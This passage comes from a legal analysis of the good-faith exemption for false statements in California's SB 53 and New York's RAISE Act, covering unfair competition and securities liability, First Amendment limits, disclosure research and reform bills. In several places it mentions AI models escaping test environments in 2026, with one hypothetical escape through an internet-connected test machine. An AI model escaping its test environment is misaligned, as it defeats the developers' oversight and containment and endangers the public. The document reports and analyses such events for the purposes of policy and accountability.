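| Unfair Competition Law, unlawful practice based on SB 53's ban | Same as SB 53 | Excused |
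| False Advertising Law | Yes, at least carelessness | Not liable |
| New York General Business Law § 349 | No | Liable if a reasonable consumer was likely to be misled |
| New York Executive Law § 63(12), fraud | No | Liable if the deception was repeated or affected several people |

#### Small penalties that add up

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. At the maximum of $2,500 each, 400 violations would come to $1 million, the same amount as SB 53's maximum. In a separate complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General described the penalties under both the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law as mandatory for each violation. The state can often collect under both laws for the same conduct.

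In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, and counted roughly 241,600 violations, mostly individual brochures and other communications. A court might count a false sentence on an AI developer's website once, or once for each customer who saw it. With the second method, penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could far exceed those under SB 53.

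#### When the Constitution protects honest speakers

A company might argue that the Constitution does not let a state punish honest statements about a matter of public debate. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) limits that argument in California. Marc Kasky accused Nike of lying in letters and press releases about working conditions at its suppliers' factories in Asia. Nike replied that it was taking part in a political debate. The Supreme Court of California ruled 4–3 against Nike, holding that a business engages in commercial speech when it makes factual claims about its own operations to likely customers. States may ban misleading commercial speech even if the speaker made an honest mistake. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it without deciding the question.

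The developer's claim about its test machines fits this description well because it is a factual statement about the company's own operations on a page meant for customers. A chief executive's essay on whether AI will end the world and testimony to a legislative committee do not fit it. In those cases, the Constitution may give an honest speaker some of the protection that the Unfair Competition Law lacks.

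### Statements the law permits and statements it only leaves unpunished

The developer's best hope under the Unfair Competition Law is a rule from *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999). Los Angeles Cellular was one of two companies licensed to provide cellular service in its area. It sold phones below cost to attract subscribers, and shops that sold only phones couldn't match its prices. A California pricing statute banned below-cost sales intended to injure competitors, but the trial judge found that the company had no such purpose. The company argued that its sales therefore could not be unfair competition.

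The Supreme Court of California disagreed. If another statute provides a safe harbor, a plaintiff cannot get around it by suing under the Unfair Competition Law. But the other statute must either bar the lawsuit or "clearly permit the conduct". A statute does not permit conduct just by failing to prohibit it. The court noted, for example, that murder is not lawful just because the statute defining robbery does not prohibit it. Since the pricing statute had only failed to ban the company's sales, the unfair competition claim could continue.

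SB 53's good-faith clause may protect a company sued under other laws if it permits false statements that are honest and reasonable, but not if it only exempts them from SB 53's own ban.

#### The argument that the clause permits the statement

*Cel-Tech* also protects conduct where lawmakers "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie". A developer could argue that the California Legislature did this when it considered false statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk and separated the honest and reasonable ones from the rest. The robbery statute is different because its drafters were not thinking about murder.

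The developer can also argue from the pricing statute in *Cel-Tech*. Section 17050 of the Business and Professions Code lists sales to which that statute's prohibitions "do not apply", including sales made in good faith to match a competitor's legal price. It would be strange if a shop could rely on that exception but still lose an unfair competition case over the same low price. The good-faith clause has the same structure as section 17050 and nearly the same verb.

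The developer could also point to the clause's history, since lawmakers added it to meet the concerns of the bill's opponents. If the Attorney General can sue over an exempt statement by citing another part of the same code, companies gained very little from the concession, because they avoid a penalty of at most $1 million but still face one with no fixed limit.

#### The argument that the clause only declines to punish it

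The text favors the state. The clause begins "This subdivision does not apply", which removes one prohibition but does not declare the statement lawful or mention lawsuits under other statutes. California lawmakers have written broader protections when they wanted them. For example, under the state's Good Samaritan law, a person who gives emergency help in good faith and without pay is not liable for civil damages, whatever legal theory the injured person uses.

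In *Lopez v. Nissan North America* (2011), a California appeals court applied a safe harbor to a claim about odometers. Drivers complained that their odometers ran slightly fast, but state rules treated an odometer as correct if its error stayed within a set tolerance. The court held that this protected Nissan from the unfair competition claim. SB 53 has no similar rule that treats an honest error as a correct statement. The Assembly committee's remark that the clause "clarifies" what is false or misleading would have supported such a rule, but the enacted wording does not.

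The consequences also support the state's position. Before 2026 the Attorney General could sue an AI developer over a misleading safety claim without proving fault. If the clause clearly permits such statements, SB 53 gave the largest AI developers a defense that sellers of ordinary products lack, even though the law was meant to make those developers more transparent. The finding on due care in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also suggests that lawmakers didn't expect disclosure rules to be enough on their own.

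In its complaint against OpenAI, the state similarly argues that although the company's technology may be new, California's laws against deceptive business practices "are not" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*).

A developer would have its strongest case if it were sued over a transparency report. SB 53 requires the report, specifies its contents, and excuses honest mistakes in it. A court might think that punishing such a mistake under a general statute would upset a balance that lawmakers struck deliberately. The argument is weaker for a product page, which the company chose to publish to sell something. But the clause doesn't distinguish between the two, and a judge who found a safe harbor for the report would need a reason to deny one for the page.

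### Clauses that keep other laws in force

Section 1424 of the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, makes the act's duties "cumulative" with duties under other law. The act's duties do not relieve anyone of those other duties, and they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The right to sue under section 349 is a remedy under existing law, so a developer that used the good-faith clause as a defense to a section 349 claim would be asking the court to limit that remedy.

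Section 349 has matching language, applying to deceptive practices "whether or not subject to any other law of this state". It also contains a safe harbor, under which compliance with the rules and statutes of the Federal Trade Commission is a "complete defense". New York's lawmakers could have used the "complete defense" wording in the RAISE Act but did not.

The developer's best reply is that section 1424 refers to the act's "duties and obligations", while the good-faith clause is an exemption. On this reading, section 1424 prevents a company from arguing that filing a transparency report excuses it from other laws, but does not determine how broadly an exemption applies. The reply is arguable but hard to reconcile with the end of the section, which preserves rights and remedies without an exception for honest mistakes.

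The RAISE Act creates no private right of action. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar Corp.* (2013), New York's highest court refused to let furniture buyers use section 349 to enforce a different consumer statute that gave them no right to sue. A customer therefore cannot sue under section 349 just by alleging that a developer broke the RAISE Act. She would have to show that the developer's statement was itself deceptive and injured her.

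California has two similar provisions. An uncodified section at the end of SB 53 makes the act's duties cumulative, in nearly the same words as New York's provision. Section 17205 of the Business and Professions Code makes remedies under the Unfair Competition Law cumulative to those under all other state laws "unless otherwise expressly provided", and the good-faith clause does not expressly provide otherwise.

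These provisions do not completely defeat a *Cel-Tech* defense. The developer could argue that the *Cel-Tech* rule was already part of the Unfair Competition Law when SB 53 passed, so a clause that preserves existing remedies also preserves their limits, including the rule that a plaintiff may not attack a safe harbor. That argument is probably correct, but the court would still have to decide whether the good-faith clause clearly permits the statement. A law that expressly preserves other remedies is unlikely to have clearly permitted conduct that those remedies cover.

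The state therefore has the better argument in both California and New York, though this is more certain in New York. The good-faith clause could still help a company indirectly, because a judge deciding on a penalty under the Unfair Competition Law might reasonably give weight to lawmakers' choice not to punish the same honest mistake under SB 53.

### The same sentence in a registration statement

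Securities law is stricter still. A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, the company is liable for material falsehoods in that statement. Its directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described the issuer's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

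Suppose the developer copies the sentence about its test machines into its registration statement before anyone discovers the contractor's mistake. Six months later a model escapes through the connected machine, customers leave, and the share price falls. People who bought shares in the offering could sue under federal law, and the company's honesty and monthly checks would not be a defense. Under SB 53, they might excuse the same sentence on the company's website. If so, they would probably excuse it in the filing too, since SB 53's ban and exemption apply wherever a statement appears. But SB 53 is a state law, so it cannot create a defense to the buyers' federal claim.

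Damages under section 11 are based on the share price. If a buyer paid the offering price of $50 and sold at $40 before suing, damages start at $10 a share. The company can reduce this by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall. If it proves that a general drop in technology stocks caused $6 of the fall, the buyer recovers $4 a share. Across 100 million shares, that would be $400 million, or 400 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

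The company can defend itself by proving that the buyer already knew the truth. It can also argue that investors would not have cared about the test machines, since the standard under section 11 is what matters to a reasonable investor, not to the public. Under *Omnicare*, a statement like "we believe the risk of a model escaping is low" would be much safer than the flat claim about internet access, as long as the company had a fair basis for it.

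Forecasts have less protection in an initial public offering than they would later. Congress created a safe harbor for many forward-looking statements in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. The older Rule 175 still applies, and it might protect a prediction of next year's revenue or spending on safety research, but it would not protect a claim about how the company's test machines are configured today.

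Companies respond to this liability by filling their registration statements with warnings, which make it harder for investors to complain later that the company hid the danger. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. In the nonprofits' complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote this warning as evidence that the company should be stopped.

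A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened only as a possibility. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court in California allowed investors to sue over filings that warned of possible privacy failures. Google had allegedly already discovered a serious one and kept quiet about it. An AI developer that warned investors its agents "could" escape from testing, when several already had, would face the same objection.

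Investors suing over ordinary statements on a website usually have to rely on a different federal rule, Rule 10b-5, which requires proof that the company intended to deceive or was at least reckless. The honest developer would probably win that case. Companies commonly state in their filings that nothing on their websites is part of the registration statement, and the difference between the two standards gives them good reason to keep website content out of it.

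## Whether the clause weakens the laws in practice

The ban on false statements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably still has some force despite the good-faith clause. The clause makes some cases harder to win, but most of the weaknesses that critics see in these laws would remain without it. A prosecutor can often avoid the clause by suing under an older law, as California did over the Hugging Face attack, but its effect still matters because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the laws written for catastrophic risk.

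### The case against the clause

A developer writes its own framework, so it chooses the tests its models must pass, and it holds most of the evidence about how those models behave. Experts disagree so widely about catastrophic risk that the developer can usually find a qualified person who shares its view. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe can therefore set an easy test, keep awkward details internal, and defend almost any estimate as honest and reasonable.

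The clause's origin adds to the suspicion that it weakens the law in practice. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, and lawmakers added the clause in the same round of concessions.

Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, while an outside expert estimates it at 1 in 1,000. Five years without a catastrophe would not settle the dispute, because there is a 99.5 percent chance of that even if the expert is right. An Attorney General would have great difficulty proving that the developer's estimate was unreasonable.

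### How much of the weakness comes from the clause

Critics are right about that estimate, but if courts follow *Omnicare*, a sincere developer would probably win even without the clause. The clause mainly protects honest and careful mistakes about facts.

Developers can write weak, vague commitments because neither law sets a minimum standard for frameworks. The good-faith clause does not cause this weakness, and it does not apply to the duty to comply with a framework.

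A more serious problem is that the developer controls the evidence. That control helps the developer less where it has to prove its own good faith, as it probably does in California.

In both states, though, the Attorney General first has to suspect that a statement is false. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of her new bill, argues that SB 53 does too little to help with this. She finds it unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met the threshold for a report to the state. She writes that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. Such a gap in required reporting would hide deliberate lies as well as honest mistakes, so closing it matters more than rewording the exemption.

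Expert disagreement can help a company defend its answer to a disputed question, but not a false statement about how many tests it ran, whether an outside laboratory saw the final model, or whether a test machine was connected to the internet. If the company gets one of these facts wrong, it has to show that it checked.

The clause does make the laws harder to enforce against false statements. A prosecutor who sues over one must prepare for a long dispute about drafts, approvals and legal advice, and can win at most $1 million in California. It will often be easier to allege that a developer violated its own framework, or to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, but that is weak evidence that the clause deterred him. Much of the case concerns what OpenAI did rather than what it said, and that law also allows an injunction and a separate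 penalty for each violation.

### Why a company might say less without it

Without the exemption, a company that published a detailed account of its tests would run more risk than one that published only what the law required, because it could owe a penalty for any important error, however carefully it had checked.

Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued about this in the comments soon after Newsom signed the bill. One wrote that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another pointed to the good-faith exemption and guessed that bad faith would be hard for prosecutors to prove. The first commenter answered that silence is still safer. The post's author replied that developers can't stay silent because they must publish frameworks and risk summaries. The first commenter objected that nothing requires them to write blog posts or appear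 on podcasts.

Both had a point. The required documents limit how much a large developer can withhold, but much of the useful information about AI risk appears elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment was not part of a required document. If a small error in such an account could lead to a penalty, a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to disclose less or nothing at all.

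The ban also covers statements that exaggerate danger. A safety researcher at a frontier developer might announce that the company's next model can probably copy itself to outside servers. If she had misread the log of an experiment and the model could not do this, her statement would be as false as a mistaken reassurance. A government that wants early warnings has good reason to excuse her if she was honest and had checked the log with reasonable care.

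The clause already protects speakers who have checked their statements, and the fear of an unfair penalty is strongest for them. That fear therefore doesn't require an exemption for careless speakers.

### Two kinds of First Amendment challenge

The First Amendment limits a state's power both to punish speech and to compel it. The good-faith clause helps the state defend the penalties for false statements, but it helps much less in defending the duty to publish.

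#### Penalties for honest mistakes

The constitutional risk is greatest when a company's speech is not commercial, as in an essay or testimony to a legislature. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may choose their own standard of liability for defaming a private person, "so long as they do not impose liability without fault". Carelessness is a kind of fault, so a state may make a newspaper pay for defaming a private person only if the newspaper was at least careless.

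The good-faith clause puts SB 53 and the RAISE Act close to that line. Without it, a developer could do everything a careful company would do and still owe a penalty for a mistake about a matter of public debate. The comparison with *Gertz* is imperfect, because a defamed person has suffered an injury and a prosecutor suing under SB 53 does not have to show one. If anything, that difference means the state needs a fault requirement more.

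Requiring proof of fault may not be enough by itself to make a ban on false statements constitutional. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six justices, without a majority opinion, struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal, even though the defendant knew his claim was false. California could reply that its ban covers only material statements about deaths and damage on a large scale. That is a good argument for applying the ban to a safety report, but a weaker one for applying it to an executive's remark in a public debate.

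#### The duty to publish

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a California social media law, AB 587. The law required large platforms to tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. X, formerly Twitter, argued that the state was forcing it to take positions on contested subjects.

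The court agreed that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The reports required a company to express views about controversial categories of speech, so the court did not treat them as ordinary commercial disclosures. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce those parts of the law.

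A developer could argue that catastrophic risk is just as contested. The state could respond that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and describe its practices in its own words, although the developer must use the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The state could also cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which gives states more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business sells. A statement about whether a company ran a test fits that description well, but an estimate of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe does not.

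Litigation over California's climate disclosure laws has made this argument more pressing. In 2024, business groups challenged SB 253, which covers greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261, which requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risks. A federal trial court refused to block either law in August 2025. The Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 that November and ruled on both laws on 9 November 2026.

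Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But the court held that the requirements to report indirect (scope 3) emissions and, under SB 261, financial risk probably violated the First Amendment. The scope 3 requirement is now on hold. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) called the decision a partial victory for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the other groups that sued. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) noted that companies' first reports on their own emissions were still due the next day.

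The ruling does not decide whether SB 53 is valid. A developer would compare its summaries of catastrophic risk to SB 261's reports, since both deal with uncertain future harm. California would compare the summaries to the emissions reports that survived, because a developer summarizes assessments of its own products. The required list of tests and results seems safer than any part of a report that requires a judgment about risk.

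SB 253's protection for honest and reasonable misstatements about scope 3 emissions did not save the duty to report those emissions, because it does not address a company's objection to being made to speak at all.

If a court struck down the duty to publish risk assessments but left the ban on false statements, a developer could protect itself by saying nothing about its assessments. The good-faith clause would then matter more, because companies would weigh the risk of a penalty each time they decided whether to speak.

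### Silence, hedging, testing and records

Even with the clause, saying nothing is the safest choice for a developer considering a particular blog post or interview. But an honest developer with good evidence risks little by speaking and may gain customers or public trust. A developer that has not checked its claims has more reason to stay silent, and the public loses less from its silence.

Hedging takes little effort, and some of it is useful. "The model failed all five tests, but we did not test it with laboratory equipment" is more informative than "the model is safe". But lawyers might weaken every sentence, even those the company has strong evidence for. The clause gives them only a modest reason to do so, because a firm claim with good support is also reasonable.

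Standard warnings do little to protect a company under the state laws, since a blanket caution does not make a false claim reasonable. Companies will probably include them anyway, because they are used to a federal securities rule under which warnings protect them more directly.

*Avoiding tests* is harder to prevent. By not running a test, a company avoids the risk of a bad result that it would have to disclose or explain. Skipping a test it promised in its framework would breach its compliance duty, so the temptation is to skip extra tests or to promise fewer tests when it next revises the framework.

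The small maximum penalty makes this worse. A company that cared only about SB 53's penalty for one false statement would save $2 million by skipping the $3 million laboratory trial in the earlier example and paying the $1 million maximum. The risk of losing a good-faith defense could not by itself persuade that company to run the trial. A real company might still run it because of possible lawsuits under other laws, its customers or its own concern about the danger.

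*Careful records*, by contrast, cost little. Suppose an employee spends a day checking a transparency report's claims against the original results and saving the evidence, at a cost of $2,000. That work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $1 million penalty by 0.2 percentage points. The clause therefore gives companies a good financial reason to make cheap checks but little financial reason to do expensive research.

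### What happened after Congress protected company forecasts

Securities law offers the best evidence of how companies respond to an exemption like this one. Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 partly because it believed that fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from publishing forecasts. The act created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as predictions of next year's sales.

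A company sued by investors over such a statement can win by showing that it labeled the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could make the forecast wrong. It can also win by showing that the statement was immaterial, or if the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

Because any one of these is enough, the safe harbor is much more generous than the good-faith clause. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a company that gives adequate warnings is protected whatever its executives believed. An honest but careless forecast is also safe, since carelessness is not actual knowledge. Neither result is possible under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The federal rule is narrower in other ways, since it covers only statements about the future and applies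 to private lawsuits, not Securities and Exchange Commission cases.

Courts have put some limits on the protection these warnings give. Investors sued the medical supplier Baxter after it missed its forecasts, and in *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004) a federal appeals court in Chicago let the case proceed. Baxter's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed, and the court could not tell at that stage whether Baxter had disclosed the most important risks.

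#### Studies of forecasts

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examined 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 passed, more of them published forecasts of earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies that had faced a higher risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if the act's safe harbor caused it. But the act applied to all listed companies at once, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison, and the technology boom may also have encouraged forecasts.

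The safe harbor did not remove companies' fear of being sued. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk studied companies involved in 827 disclosure-related class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. These companies gave investors less information after the lawsuits than before, even though the safe harbor was in force throughout.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared companies whose exposure to lawsuits changed after three legal events with similar companies that were not affected. Companies published fewer earnings forecasts when the risk of lawsuits fell and more when it rose. The change was mainly in forecasts of bad news. A likely explanation is that warning investors early can reduce the damages a company will owe when its share price falls.

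That explanation fits the AI laws poorly. Revealing a bad test result early does not reduce a developer's liability in the same way, because the maximum penalty does not rise as its share price falls. The ban on false statements also does not usually apply when a developer says nothing. The threat of an SB 53 penalty is therefore less likely than the threat of a shareholder suit to produce early warnings, and more likely to produce caution.

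#### Studies of warnings

The safe harbor also gave companies a reason to write better warnings, and some did. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found in *Carrot or Stick?* that while risk warnings were voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more of them, updated them more from year to year and wrote them more readably than other companies did. The other companies caught up after the Securities and Exchange Commission made the warnings compulsory in 2005.

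*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that judges and regulators were less likely to find fault with companies' risk warnings when the warnings were longer and more standardized. If state judges treated AI developers the same way, developers would learn to publish 40 pages of general warnings instead of one page about a test that went badly.

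#### How far the results transfer

These studies moderately support the view that some protection encourages companies to speak. They provide much less evidence about whether those companies speak accurately, which is the purpose of the state ban. A company that exaggerates its sales forecast soon loses credibility because investors can check the forecast within a year, but nobody can check a low estimate of catastrophic risk that way. Listed companies also face questions from analysts every quarter. There are thousands of listed companies but only a handful of companies that build frontier models, and one of that handful could change its publication policy for reasons unrelated to the law.

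The good-faith clause also requires more of a speaker than the federal safe harbor does. It probably encourages disclosure less, if at all, but it should lead to fewer careless claims.

### Other ways to write the exemption

Lawmakers could return to New York's original rule and penalize only statements that a company knew were false. This would make the law easier to defend under the First Amendment and reassure honest employees, but it would also protect a company that never opened its own test results. *Alvarez* suggests that even a knowledge requirement would not guarantee that courts would uphold the law.

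A more promising change would protect an honest and reasonable mistake only if the company had disclosed the evidence behind its claim. Readers could then see when a confident claim was based on five short tests. Some evidence about biological weapons or cyberattacks is too dangerous to publish, so the law would have to let a company file it confidentially with the state on the day it made the statement, which would prevent it from inventing its reasons later. The condition would be hardest to meet for quick answers in interviews, and lawmakers could sensibly limit it to written reports.

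The table compares these rules for a false and material statement.

| The company's conduct | Present clause | Knowledge standard | Evidence must be disclosed | No exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked carefully, disclosed its evidence | Excused | Excused | Excused | Liable |
| Checked carefully, disclosed nothing | Excused | Excused | Liable | Liable |
| Believed the statement but did not check | Liable | Excused | Liable | Liable |
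| Knew the statement was false | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

New York could improve its law without a new statute. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act deals with rulemaking by the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office could, for example, require developers to keep the evidence for every claim in a transparency report, or it could specify what an accurate summary of a test must include. A developer that ignored such a rule would have trouble arguing that its statement was reasonable.

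The office could not take away an exemption that the legislature granted. The Attorney General, rather than the office, brings the lawsuits, and a judge would still decide what was reasonable. If the rules are detailed, companies may also treat the required checks as the most they can be expected to do. A recordkeeping rule would avoid much of that problem because it would not tell developers which tests to run.

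Independent evaluators would do more to reduce a company's control over the evidence. California enacted two laws on them in September 2026. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes a system for certifying independent verification organizations and standards for the independence and integrity of AI auditors. If an evaluator had warned a developer that a claim was too strong, the developer would find it hard to defend the claim as reasonable without explaining why it disagreed.

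An evaluator's approval could also become an easy defense, particularly if the developer chose the evaluator and decided what it could see. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits.

### California's plans to strengthen SB 53

Recent official and expert proposals focus more on verification than on the exemption. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues calls SB 53's approach "trust but verify". Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own practices and disclose their evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. The report recommends building a stronger evaluation system, ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

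On this view, the good-faith clause is tolerable as long as outside checks on companies' claims work. A company that expects an informed outsider to examine its claims is less able to rely on sincerity as a defense. The report's summary also describes SB 53 as a first step, intended to produce evidence for later policy. The law would produce less of that evidence if companies stopped volunteering information.

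California's Government Operations Agency went further in a report released on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California (2026), in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, listed its main recommendations:

- The state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testers should examine models during training, development and deployment.
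- Companies should report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have power to cap AI systems' development of their own successors.

None of these concerns the clause directly, but baseline standards would change how it works. At present a judge has to work out what a careful developer would have done, guided by little except the company's framework and industry practice. A state standard that required outside specialists to spend, say, 20 hours attacking a safeguard would give the judge a starting point. A developer that announced a safeguard was "thoroughly tested" after two hours could no longer argue that the phrase had no agreed meaning.

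Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill along these lines, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. It would revise SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *RTFB* that Attorney General Bonta, the California Department of Justice, and the advocacy group Encode are formal co-sponsors. Mowshowitz supports the bill and expects it to pass in similar form once its technical problems are fixed.

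Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention the good-faith clause, so it leaves open whether AB 1 would keep it. The bill revises SB 53, so the clause would stay unless the bill deletes or rewrites it. Lawmakers can also amend the bill before they vote.

Even if the clause doesn't change, AB 1 would make it harder for a company to benefit from weak evidence. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, so those companies would no longer be the only ones with access to their tests. Every frontier developer would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it. That would reduce the advantage of not testing, at least for the risks the law covers.

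The bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours and would expand the definition of those incidents to include the kinds of escape that happened in the summer of 2026. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident. With less time to investigate, developers would make more honest mistakes in their first reports, and a judge would have to consider the deadline when deciding whether a mistaken statement was reasonable.

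AB 1 would bring more statements and more companies under the law. According to Mowshowitz, it treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a catastrophic risk, and lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations. Anthropic's sentence about how much AI had accelerated its research would then be much easier to bring within the ban. A dispute like the one with METR would be more likely to depend on whether the company had been honest and reasonable.
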